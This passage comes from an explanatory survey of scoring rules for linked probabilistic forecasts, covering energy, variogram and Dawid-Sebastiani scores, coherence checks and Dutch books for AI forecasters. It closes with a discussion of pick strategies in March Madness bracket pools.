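det Σ is the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks as the forecast becomes narrower or its correlations become stronger. The second term is the squared error relative to the spread the forecast implies. Lower scores are better. The rule is equivalent to the log score when the forecast is a multivariate normal distribution (*Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, 2024). It is proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasts with the same averages and covariances always get the same score.

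This rule can't score a forecast that treats the outcomes as perfectly linked, as Anna's does, because its covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and no inverse. If she instead gives 0.49 to each likely combination and 0.01 to each of the others, she scores −4.3 when the measures have the same outcome and 44.7 when they don't. Ben scores −0.8 either way.

Ziel and Berk (2019) ran into this problem in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* when they compared nine simple models of monthly airline passenger numbers. Six of the models assumed that errors in consecutive months were perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively. Those six had Dawid-Sebastiani scores in the hundreds of thousands, while the other three scored between 91 and 96. A scorer who estimates the covariance matrix from scenarios also needs more scenarios than questions.

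### Building a rule from simpler ones

The variogram score combines two steps from Pic and colleagues. It transforms the forecast and the outcome in the same way, then adds up proper scores of the results. The transformation takes the gap between the values of two questions, and the proper score is squared error. The total is easy to interpret because each part measures something the scorer chose.

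A joint forecast can be scored on the number of measures that pass. The ranked probability score does this by adding up the squared errors in the forecast chances of "none", "one or fewer" and so on. Anna scores 0.5 and Ben scores 0.625 by this rule. The tournament rank probability score applies the same idea to final placings. A finance minister may need to know only how many measures pass, but the count doesn't show which measure passed.

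The transformation can also be a decision. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) uses the fact that the cost of acting on a forecast is a proper score. Suppose the minister can pay 1 for insurance, and without it will lose 3 if both measures pass. Anna's forecast implies an expected loss of 1.5 without insurance, so the minister insures and pays 1. Ben's implies 0.75, so the minister doesn't insure and loses 1.5 on average. Carla's forecast leads to the same choice as Anna's and gets the same score, so the rule isn't strictly proper. Raeth and Ludwig add this rule to the energy score and prove that a positively weighted sum of a strictly proper rule and a proper one is strictly proper.

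| Rule | Anna | Ben | Carla, if both pass | Carla, if both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint log (higher is better) | −0.693 | −1.386 | 0 | minus infinity |
| Joint Brier | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 |
| Energy | 0.354 | 0.427 | 0 | 1.414 |
| Variogram | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Dawid-Sebastiani | undefined | −0.77 | undefined | undefined |
| Two separate Brier scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Ranked probability score on the number that pass | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 | 2 |

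Weights keep a scoring rule proper only if they don't depend on the outcome. An airport that cares most about mornings when both flights are late might want to count those mornings nine times. Allen and colleagues explain that this makes a proper rule improper because forecasters then do best by reweighting their beliefs in the same way. Someone who believes there is a 17% chance that both flights will be late would do best to report 9 × 0.17 / (9 × 0.17 + 0.83), or 65%. The airport should instead add the question "will both be late?" and give it the same high weight every morning.

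### How well the rules detect a wrong link

The honest forecaster's advantage under a strictly proper rule may be too small to detect in a realistic number of forecasts. Four simulation studies have tested this, with conflicting results for the energy score.

Pinson and Tastu (2013) started the argument with *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*. They simulated pairs of normally distributed quantities and measured the percentage by which the energy score worsened when the forecast had the wrong average, variance or correlation. Errors in the average worsened it a great deal, but errors in correlation had very little effect. When the two quantities always moved together but the forecast treated them as independent, the expected score was only 7.4% worse, and with many quantities the limit stayed below 15%. When the true correlation was 0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.4, the loss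 was under 2%. They conjectured that the energy score could hardly distinguish forecasts that differed only in how the quantities were related.

The limits apply to normal distributions. Ben's energy score is 21% worse than Anna's. For thirty yes-or-no questions all decided by one coin flip, a forecast that assumes independence would score about 41% worse than the correct one. Real questions are usually less strongly correlated.

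Scheuerer and Hamill's abstract reports that the variogram score was "distinctly more discriminative" about correlations, both in simulations and in wind forecasts for five sites in Colorado. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* that the true model in the simulations was a normal or Poisson distribution with 5 or 15 quantities, and the test was whether it got the best average score. Only the variogram score with power 0.5 had no ranking problems.

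Ziel and Berk objected to comparing scoring rules by the percentage change in their scores. They repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 forecasts of 16,384 scenarios each and found the same small percentages for the energy score. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast of 0.3, the energy score worsened by 5%, the variogram score with power 1 by about 25%, and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by about 175%. They then applied the Diebold-Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error, and most of the energy score's disadvantage vanished. With a true correlation of 0, the test statistic for the energy score reached about 4 once the forecast correlation rose to 0.4 or fell to −0.5. The thresholds were 0.4 and −0.4 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which suits normal data perfectly, and 0.6 and −0.5 for the variogram score.

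Percentage differences in expected score are a misleading way to compare scoring rules, as the two winter flights show. Each flight has a 26% chance of delay, and there is a 17% chance that both are late. A forecaster who has the separate probabilities right but assumes independence has a worse expected score than an honest one who knows the link, by 3.9% under the energy score, 7.9% under the joint Brier score and 28% under the variogram score. But switching between these rules multiplies the difference between the two forecasters' scores by the same factor on every possible outcome, so the noise changes by that factor too. The honest forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error after about 56 independent mornings under any of the three, and after about 58 under the joint log score.

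That exact tie holds only for two yes-or-no questions on which the forecasters agree about the separate probabilities. Ziel and Berk's other experiments show that the rules differ more in complicated cases. In one, a household takes a shower at six, seven or eight each morning, so exactly one of three hours has a peak in electricity use. One wrong model gave each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a peak. It has the right separate probabilities but predicts no shower on 30% of days and three on 4%. Only strictly proper rules reliably catch errors like this. The energy score distinguished the true model from all seven wrong ones, while the variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores each failed to do so for at least one.

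Alexander and colleagues reached the opposite ranking with more realistic models. They fitted eight models to each of three sets of daily financial data: exchange rates, interest rates and commodity indices, with eight series in each set. They then took one model as the truth, drew 5,000 outcomes from it on a date in each quarter, and counted how often a wrong model got a better score than the true one. The following figures are for the case where the truth was a model with changing correlations:

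| Rule | How often a wrong model beat the true one on a single outcome |
|---|---|
| Variogram, power 0.5 | 31–32% |
| Variogram, power 1, and energy | 39–42% |
| Variogram, power 2 | 50–54% |

The order was broadly the same when other models served as the truth, although the energy score often beat the variogram score with power 1 on interest rates. Alexander and colleagues judged the variogram score with power 0.5 the best overall. Their data also support Ziel and Berk's complaint about percentages, because power 2 produced by far the largest relative gaps between models (an average ratio of 78, against 1.23 for the energy score) yet led to the most mistakes.

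The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Ziel and Berk tested the variogram score only with power 1, which did about as well as the energy score in the financial study too. They also included wrong models with shifted averages, which the variogram score can't detect. The two studies also measure success differently. An error rate is how often the wrong model scores better on a single outcome, regardless of the margin, while the Diebold-Mariano test uses the size of the differences, so a rule can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

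None of the four studies simulated sets of yes-or-no questions. The variogram score's power has no effect on such questions, so the case for 0.5 over 1 or 2 applies only to numerical forecasts. The score does not detect a shared error in either kind of forecast.

Strictly proper rules can also disagree with each other on real data. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, trained a model to forecast five weather variables at Korean stations. When they removed the correlations and kept the separate forecasts, the joint log score fell by 2.3 to 4.6 per station, so the forecast typically gave the observed weather a tenth to a hundredth of its former probability density. The Brier score for a rare combination of hot and dry weather barely changed, and it was slightly better without the correlations at most lead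 times. In another test, they let the model be more certain about variables that are almost copies of each other, and the joint log score improved at all six lead times while the energy score got worse at five.

These results support the advice that Pic and colleagues quote from Scheuerer and Hamill, to look at several scores before drawing conclusions. A contest still needs a single score, so its organiser should decide how to combine the scores before anyone submits a forecast.

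### Small sets of scenarios

The energy score's formula assumes that the scorer knows the whole forecast. With m scenarios X₁, …, Xₘ, the scorer has to estimate it, and the ordinary estimate is

(1/m) Σ |Xᵢ − x| − (1/(2m²)) ΣΣ |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|

The double sum runs over all m² pairs, including the m pairs that match a scenario with itself. Those distances are zero, so the estimate understates the spread of the forecast and gives too little credit for it. On average the score comes out too high by

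E|X − X′| / (2m)

This extra penalty grows with the true spread, so forecasters can reduce it by drawing their scenarios from a narrower distribution than they believe in.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance and submits five random scenarios. Drawing them from that belief gives an expected score of 0.09 + 0.09/5 = 0.108. Submitting five scenarios in which the event never happens gives a better (lower) expected score of 0.09 + 0.1² = 0.100. This estimate therefore rewards exaggeration. With m scenarios, the best strategy is to multiply the distance between one's belief and one half by m/(m − 1), stopping at 0 or 1. For example, a forecaster who believes 30% and submits five scenarios should draw them from 25%.

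The "fair" energy score corrects this by averaging only over pairs of different scenarios, replacing 2m² with 2m(m − 1). Its expected value equals the exact energy score of the distribution behind the scenarios. In the example, honest draws have an expected score of 0.09, and the five identical scenarios still score 0.10. Raeth and Ludwig use this version for training, and a growing number of weather models are also trained on scores computed from small samples.

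The correction depends on how the scenarios were generated. *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles* (2019) points out that scores adjusted for the number of scenarios are unbiased if the scenarios are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two makes no statistical difference. A set that mixes runs from several models needs a different adjustment.

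Hand-picked scenarios are a bigger problem in a contest. Suppose Anna submits two, one where both measures pass and one where neither does. The average distance to the outcome and half the distance between the scenarios are both 0.707, so her fair energy score, the difference between them, is a perfect 0 whatever parliament does. Someone 90% sure that the bill would pass could submit the same two scenarios and also score 0, while honest random draws would have an expected score of 0.127. The ordinary estimate treats the two scenarios as the whole forecast and gives 0.354, the correct score for a 50-50 report. The fair score is therefore safe only if the scorer runs the forecaster's program to draw the scenarios, or can check that the draws were random.

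With 1,000 scenarios, the bias in the ordinary estimate is only a two-thousandth of the average distance between scenarios, so the choice of estimate hardly matters. Large sets also help the scorer tell forecasters apart. In the shower experiment, Ziel and Berk found that the energy score needed about 1,000 scenarios to approach its full power to detect some wrong models, and for the hardest cases even 16,384 might not have been enough. The variogram score worked about as well with 16 or 32 scenarios as with thousands. They noted that published weather studies had used as few as 8 scenarios.

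Large sets of scenarios take longer to score, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of scenarios. Ziel and Berk suggest comparing each scenario with only a few others, which keeps the estimate usable but makes it slightly less precise. Scoring also takes longer when a forecast covers more quantities. Pinson and Tastu needed more than 12 hours on eight processor cores to score a year of hourly wind forecasts with 645 quantities and only ten scenarios for each hour.

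### Matching the rule to the report

For most sets of linked yes-or-no questions, the joint log score is the best choice if forecasters can give a chain of conditional probabilities, because it stays sensitive as the number of questions grows and needs no sampling. If they can give only scenarios, the energy score is the safest single rule, and separate Brier and variogram scores help explain why one forecaster beat another.

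| What forecasters submit | Rule | Strictly proper for the joint forecast? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of conditional probabilities, or a short list of combinations | Joint log | Yes | A zero is fatal, so set a minimum for each step |
| A short list of combinations, where one zero should not decide the contest | Joint Brier | Yes | Almost no sensitivity beyond a handful of questions |
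| Separate probabilities and all pairs | Brier on each question plus variogram on each pair | Only for two questions | Misses links among three or more events |
| About 1,000 scenarios or more | Energy | Yes | Heavy computing; small percentage differences can still be real |
| A few dozen scenarios that the scorer draws | Fair energy | Yes, on average over the draws | Forecasters can game it if they pick the scenarios |
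| A few scenarios that forecasters pick | Ordinary energy | Yes, among the forecasts that so few scenarios can express | Coarse probabilities |
| Averages and covariances of roughly normal quantities | Dawid-Sebastiani | No | Breaks down when quantities are perfectly linked |
| Any joint forecast, when only a total matters | Ranked probability score on the total | No | Different joint forecasts can imply the same total |

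## Finding and repairing forecasts that contradict each other

Forecasters can contradict themselves when they answer linked questions separately, for example by giving each of two flights a 26% chance of delay but a 30% chance that both are late. Submitting a chain of conditional probabilities instead prevents this. AI forecasters are especially prone to contradictions because they usually answer each question in a new session, without seeing their other answers. A scorer can find these contradictions before any question resolves.

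### What coherence requires

A set of forecasts is coherent if a single joint forecast could produce every number in it. For small sets this comes down to a few rules:

| Linked questions | What coherence requires | A contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | The probabilities add up to 1 | Rain 0.6, no rain 0.5 |
| Outcomes of which exactly one will happen | The probabilities add up to 1 | Three candidates at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 |
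| One event that implies another | The first is no likelier than the second | Winning by 5 points 0.5, winning by 1 point 0.4 |
| Two events and both together | "Both" is no likelier than either event, and at least their sum minus 1 | Each flight late 0.26, both late 0.3 |
| A conditional and a joint probability | P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) | First flight late 0.26, second late if the first is 0.9, both late 0.17 |
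| An event and a possible cause | The overall probability is the weighted average over the cause | Snow 0.2, delay 0.9 with snow and 0.1 without, delay overall 0.4 (it should be 0.26) |

A complete check has to search for one joint forecast that matches all the numbers, because checking questions two at a time can miss contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three events a probability of 0.5 and gives every pair a zero chance of happening together. Each pair passes the rule for "both", but the three probabilities add up to 1.5. Events that exclude one another can't have probabilities that add up to more than 1.

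Coherent forecasts can still miss how events are linked. Anna's and Ben's forecasts for the tax cut and the pension rise were both coherent, although Ben had missed the link. If two flights each have a 26% chance of delay, any probability from 0 to 26% that both are late is coherent, so a forecaster who ignores the snow can still pass the check.

### A contradiction always costs points

Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a forecaster gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The total is 1.3, so the forecaster takes 0.1 off each. The summed Brier score improves whoever wins:

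| Winner | Score for 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | Score for 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Second candidate | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Third candidate | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The forecaster gains 0.03 without learning anything about the candidates. De Finetti showed that every incoherent set of forecasts can be improved this way under the Brier score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extends the result to every continuous, strictly proper rule, as long as the scores on the separate questions are added up. It proves that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total whatever happens. It also proves that if a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every case.

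The proof is easiest to see as geometry. The three possible results are the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) lies off the triangle, and the nearest point on the triangle is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The summed Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual result. The line from the forecast to its nearest point meets the triangle at a right angle, so by Pythagoras, moving to that point lowers the score by 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 whichever result occurs. If the nearest point is on an edge of the triangle, the score can fall by more than the squared distance moved for some results, but never by less. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with the expected loss from reporting one probability when another is true.

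The best repair therefore depends on the scoring rule. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, show that for the log score the forecaster should shift the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of all three candidates by the same amount. This turns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 into about 0.394, 0.303 and 0.303, and improves the summed log score by 0.063 whoever wins. A repair suited to the Brier score can do very badly under the log score. It moves 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which has a log score of minus infinity if the third candidate wins.

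The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total score, so the score on an individual forecast can get worse. If the first candidate wins, lowering that forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 worsens its score, but the improvements on the other two more than make up for it.

### Betting against the forecasts

De Finetti also gave an argument based on bets, in which each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor who sells the forecaster one ticket on each candidate collects 1.3 and pays out 1, for a guaranteed profit of 0.3. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the forecasts are incoherent.

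The size of the guaranteed profit measures how badly the forecasts conflict, and it can be calculated before the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the bettor to a total stake of 1 and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the largest guaranteed profit. For the three candidates, it is 0.1. They prove that this profit always equals the smallest amount by which the forecaster could adjust every probability to make the set coherent. Adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions.

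Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a bettor who trades in a logarithmic market like Hanson's. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability r, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that an event happens and 0.6 that it doesn't, a bettor can move the two prices to 0.45 and 0.55 and gain 0.01 whether or not the event happens. The forecaster's summed log score would have improved by the same amount with those corrected probabilities.

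The two measures differ near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite add up to 1.1, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs miss 1 by 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar's profit is 0.05 for each pair, but the logarithmic profit is nearly six times as large for the second pair as for the first. The logarithmic version suits a scorer who cares whether a rare disaster has a 1% or an 11% chance.

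### How often AI forecasters contradict themselves

Paleka and colleagues tested language models from 2024 on ten logical conditions, including most of those in the table above. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had a model write related ones such as "P and Q" or "Q, given P", and asked the forecaster each question separately. A set of forecasts failed if it allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01, about what forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite would allow. On the questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite, 56% of those on two wordings of the same question, and 24% of those on "P and Q".

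Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next-day return would fall in each of four ranges, and in each combination of two or three of those ranges, for a total of 14 events. They did this for 100 pairs of a stock and a date, and asked about each event in a separate session. The average profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions in a model's forecasts ranged from $0.002 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

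Further experiments tested only GPT-OSS-120B. Adding joint questions about two stocks raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the total profit in the basic test. Irrelevant remarks also raised it, including a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Averaging five answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the contradictions. A scorer who wants coherent answers can try that first, though nobody has shown that it works as well for other models or for questions with less obvious links.

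Newer models pass the simplest checks but still have trouble with shared causes. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models short records from which they had to infer something hidden, such as whether a news source was careful. In separate calls, each model estimated the chance of an event, the chance of each hidden state, and the chance of the event given each state. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the weighted averages of their own conditional answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Every model was nearly coherent on the invented problems that stated all the numbers. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and the event required several claims to be true, where Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was as large as the one between 50% and 69%.

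Some forecasts contradict each other without breaking any law of probability. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an AI agent that puts an 8% chance on Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance on Russia invading Austria. Together, these forecasts imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it will invade Austria, which is implausible.

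### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

Models with more coherent forecasts are usually more accurate. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, the rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91. The corresponding correlation was 0.85 in FutureSearch's test of nine agents on 1,430 questions. FutureSearch measured inconsistency by how far a reviewing model had to move each agent's forecasts to make them consistent. This measure also includes disagreement with the reviewing model, because that model's own judgments affect which forecasts it labels inconsistent.

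Much of the relationship between consistency and accuracy may exist because more capable models do better at both. In Paleka and colleagues' study, the guaranteed profit over all ten checks had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from news articles. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations with the same Brier scores that were almost as high, at 0.55 and 0.38. The correlations also varied widely between checks, from 0.92 and 0.71 for the check on P, "Q, given P" and "P and Q" to 0.60 and −0.36 for the check on an event and its opposite.

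Potash's comparison within each model avoids this problem. In all seven models, answers with larger contradictions also had larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that disagree can't both be right, but a contradiction is still a useful warning about a particular forecast.

### When a repair improves accuracy

The dominance theorem guarantees that repair improves the total score across a set of related questions. That guarantee doesn't apply when people care about only one of the questions and use the others to check it, as they often do.

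*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1 point at 40% and by at least 5 points at 50%. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both numbers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first number was already right and the repair makes it worse. The expected Brier score summed over both questions improves by 0.015 in either case, but in the second case someone who needs only the first forecast is worse off.

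Yuan and colleagues tested several repairs on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.1 made the original forecasts using web search. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote related questions for each one, such as its opposite, a set of alternatives and easier or harder versions, to form groups of about seven questions. GPT-5.1 forecast those too. The researchers then trained a small model to read the whole group, including GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revise the forecasts. They rewarded it for accuracy, coherence and staying close to the original forecasts. The Brier scores below cover only the original questions.

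| Repair | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations of "must add up to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, with no penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without the original reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent forecast | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to make the group coherent | +4.0% | −100% |

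The simple projection helped a little on average, and the two methods that removed every contradiction were among the least useful for accuracy. GPT-5.1 made the forecasts worse when it had to reconcile them without seeing its earlier reasoning. The trained model was about as accurate without the penalty for contradictions, and the difference was well within chance. It was also nearly as accurate, at −8.9%, when it read ten forecasts of the same question instead of forecasts of related questions. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from training a model to reread the evidence, and coherence was a separate benefit.

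Paleka and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler method. Their program took a forecast from GPT-4o-mini, asked it a related question, found the coherent pair of answers that gave the bettor the largest guaranteed profit, and returned the corrected answer to the first question. This reduced contradictions on the conditions it targeted but didn't reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other conditions. The corrected answers can still violate the targeted condition. If the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the program returns about 0.55 for the first question and 0.65 for the second, though the two should be equal.

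A repair that splits the difference assumes that the numbers are equally trustworthy. Potash found that their relative accuracy depends on the model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers contradicted each other badly, the weighted average of its conditional answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports that building a broad prediction from narrower ones made one system more accurate and another less accurate. A scorer with enough resolved questions can measure which kind of answer is more accurate for a given forecaster and give it more weight.

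FutureSearch repaired the forecasts using a model's judgement of what was plausible. All nine agents' Brier scores improved afterwards, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. The least consistent agents tended to improve the most.

Even the simple projection is hard to compute for a large set of questions, because there are so many possible combinations of answers. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a way to repair the forecasts for one small group of related questions at a time. Each repair never worsens the summed Brier score, however the questions resolve, but the final set may still contain contradictions that can't be seen within any single group.

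A scorer can also repair every submission automatically and score the result. The rule remains proper because a forecaster who has coherent beliefs and reports them is scored on exactly those beliefs, and no other report has a better expected score. The scorer should choose the repair method that matches the scoring rule and announce it in advance.

### Coherent and wrong

For any incoherent forecast, the dominance theorem guarantees that some coherent forecast scores better, but many other coherent forecasts score much worse. Suppose the three candidates' true chances are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A forecast that the first is certain to win is coherent but has an expected Brier score of 1.2. The incoherent forecast of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 has an expected score of 0.69, close to the best possible 0.66. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) also points out that a forecaster's probabilities can match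 how often events happen and still contradict one another.

Accuracy and coherence can also change separately. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model on the outcomes of past questions cut the guaranteed loss from its "P and Q" forecasts by 75%, but raised the guaranteed loss from its forecasts of an event and its opposite by 46%.

This matters most when coherence itself earns a reward, whether in a contest or, as Andrews proposes, as one part of an AI model's training. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes their checks on opposites, on paraphrases and on the weighted average over a possible cause. By the conditions they list, it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the one that splits "P or Q" into "P" and "Q but not P", and the two that multiply conditional probabilities. When Paleka and colleagues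 measured contradictions by guaranteed profit, those last two had the highest correlations with accuracy, so a scorer who can run only a few checks should start with them.

Logical checks cannot catch a slightly more careful version of the same trick. A forecaster can answer 0.5 to every basic question, treat the questions as independent, and calculate the rest, giving 0.25 to "P and Q" and 0.75 to "P or Q". If the basic questions have no logical links to one another, these answers never contradict each other, and no bettor can make a guaranteed profit from them. But they contain no information about the world, and the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every basic question, whatever happens.

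## Scoring brackets and prediction pools

A tournament bracket is always internally consistent, because a team can win a later game only if the bracket also has it winning the earlier ones. But it describes a single scenario and treats it as certain. Every March, Americans fill in brackets for the men's college basketball tournament and enter them in pools, where each entrant pays a stake and the highest scorers take the money. *The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness* (Decary, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey finding that more than 40 million people filled in 149 million brackets in 2019. Brackets scored by the usual points rule record very little of what entrants believe, and the prizes often give entrants a reason to pick teams they expect to lose.

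### Points that double each round

After a preliminary round, 64 teams play 63 games over six rounds. Entrants pick the winner of every game before the first one starts. Under the standard rule, the 32 first-round games are worth 1 point each, and the value of a game doubles every round, up to 32 for the final. Each round is therefore worth 32 points in total, and a perfect bracket scores 192. An entrant who picks the right champion earns points for that team in all six rounds, for a total of 63, almost a third of the maximum. The sports broadcaster ESPN multiplies all the points by ten.

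The expected score of a bracket is

Σ (points for the game) × (chance that the team picked wins that game)

How strongly an entrant favors a team has no effect on the pick. Someone who gives a team a 51% chance in a first-round game will usually make the same pick, and get the same points, as someone who gives it 99%.

A pick doesn't always show which team the entrant expects to win. Suppose an entrant gives A a 55% chance of beating B in a semifinal, but thinks B would have a 70% chance of winning the final if it got there, and A only 40%. B's chance of winning the title is then 0.45 × 0.7, or 31.5%, and A's is 22%. Suppose also that the other two semifinalists have equal chances of winning the title. If a semifinal is worth 1 point and the final 2, the bracket with the most expected points has B beating A, although the entrant thinks A will probably win that game.

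### Four teams and ten entrants

A small tournament shows how a pool changes the best bracket. A plays B and C plays D in the semifinals, and the winners meet in the final. A beats B with probability 0.6, and C beats D with probability 0.55. In the final, A would beat either opponent with probability 0.6, and B would beat either with probability 0.5. The title chances are:

- A: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- B: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
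- C: 0.55 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.242
- D: 0.45 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.198

A correct pick earns 1 point in each semifinal and 2 in the final. To find the bracket with the most expected points, an entrant can work out the best bracket for each possible champion and compare their totals. With A as champion, the title pick adds 2 × 0.36 expected points, A's semifinal adds 0.6, and the likelier winner of the other semifinal adds 0.55, which totals 1.87. The totals for C, D and B are 1.634, 1.446 and 1.35. In 2001, Kaplan and Garstka published an exact method for full-sized tournaments. It uses dynamic programming, which solves each small part of a problem once and reuses the answers.

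Now suppose ten people each submit one bracket, the highest score takes the whole prize, and ties split it. Nine rivals have all submitted the bracket with the most expected points: A and C reach the final, and A wins. If the tenth entrant does the same, everyone ties and the entrant gets 10% of the prize. If the tenth entrant changes only the champion, to C, expected points fall to 1.634. But C wins the title 24.2% of the time, and the entrant then takes everything. When B or D wins, all ten tie. The expected share is

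0.242 + 0.398 × 0.1 = 0.282

or about 28%. The same calculation for every possible bracket gives:

| Finalists picked | Champion picked | Expected points | Expected share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A | 1.87 | 10% |
| A and D | A | 1.77 | 45% |
| A and C | C | 1.63 | 28% |
| A and D | D | 1.45 | 29% |
| B and C | C | 1.43 | 53% |
| B and C | B | 1.35 | 40% |
| B and D | B | 1.25 | 31% |
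| B and D | D | 1.25 | 31% |

The bracket with the most expected points wins less of the prize on average than any other bracket. The best bracket picks B to beat A, although the entrant gives B a 40% chance, and wins more than half the prize on average.

Changes that give up few expected points, such as swapping C for D in a semifinal, work so well here only because the rivals' brackets are identical, so a single point decides the contest. Suppose instead that six rivals submit the favourite bracket and the other three each pick a different final: "A beats D", "C beats A" and "B beats C". The favourite bracket is now worth 2.8% of the prize to a tenth entrant. D is the least likely champion of the four, but nobody else has picked it, so the best choice is either of the two brackets with D as champion, worth 19.8%.

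### What studies of real pools found

Entrants in real pools do tend to pick the same teams. Metrick (1996), in *March madness?*, found that they pick the favourites too often, and Decary and colleagues list three later studies with the same finding. Baylor won the 2021 tournament, but nearly 40% of entrants in the official pool had picked Gonzaga, according to the University of Minnesota's *ISyE students win at MinneAnalytics March Madness competition* (2021).

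Picking the correct champion earns so many points that the winner of a large pool has usually done so. Entrants can therefore estimate their chance of winning with a given champion by dividing the team's title chance by the number of people who picked it. Suppose that in a pool of 1,000, 400 people pick a team with a 30% chance and 50 people pick a team with a 15% chance. Each person who picked the second team has about a 0.3% chance of winning the pool, compared with about 0.075% for each person who picked the favourite, which is less than the 0.1% they would have if the winner were drawn at random.

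*Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools* (Clair and Letscher, 2007) models how entrants pick in order to find the brackets with the best expected return. In large pools, these did better than the brackets with the most expected points, "often by orders of magnitude". The best strategy depends on the size of the pool, because when someone picks strong favourites in a small pool, few other entrants will have the same bracket and split the prize. Tom Adams, who writes about bracket methods, gives similar advice in the magazine *Significance*. He says that most people pick the favourite as champion too often and pick too many upsets in the early rounds, and he recommends picking a mild upset as champion and favourites in most or all other games.

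These gains assume that the entrant knows the teams' real chances and can guess what rivals will pick, so the direction of the advice is more reliable than the estimated size of the gain.

Adams also reports that the inventors of the bracket pool wanted to settle who knew most about college basketball. In one experiment he describes, people who listed reasons for their predictions got 65.2% of games right, and people who went by instinct got 70.4%. The betting market's favourites won 78.1% of the time. So knowing more about the teams may not help much even with picking winners, and entrants in a pool also have to outguess each other.

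### Entering many brackets

Entrants in the 2019 survey submitted an average of 3.7 brackets each. When only an entrant's best bracket counts, submitting brackets with different outcomes is hedging, since no one believes several incompatible brackets at once.

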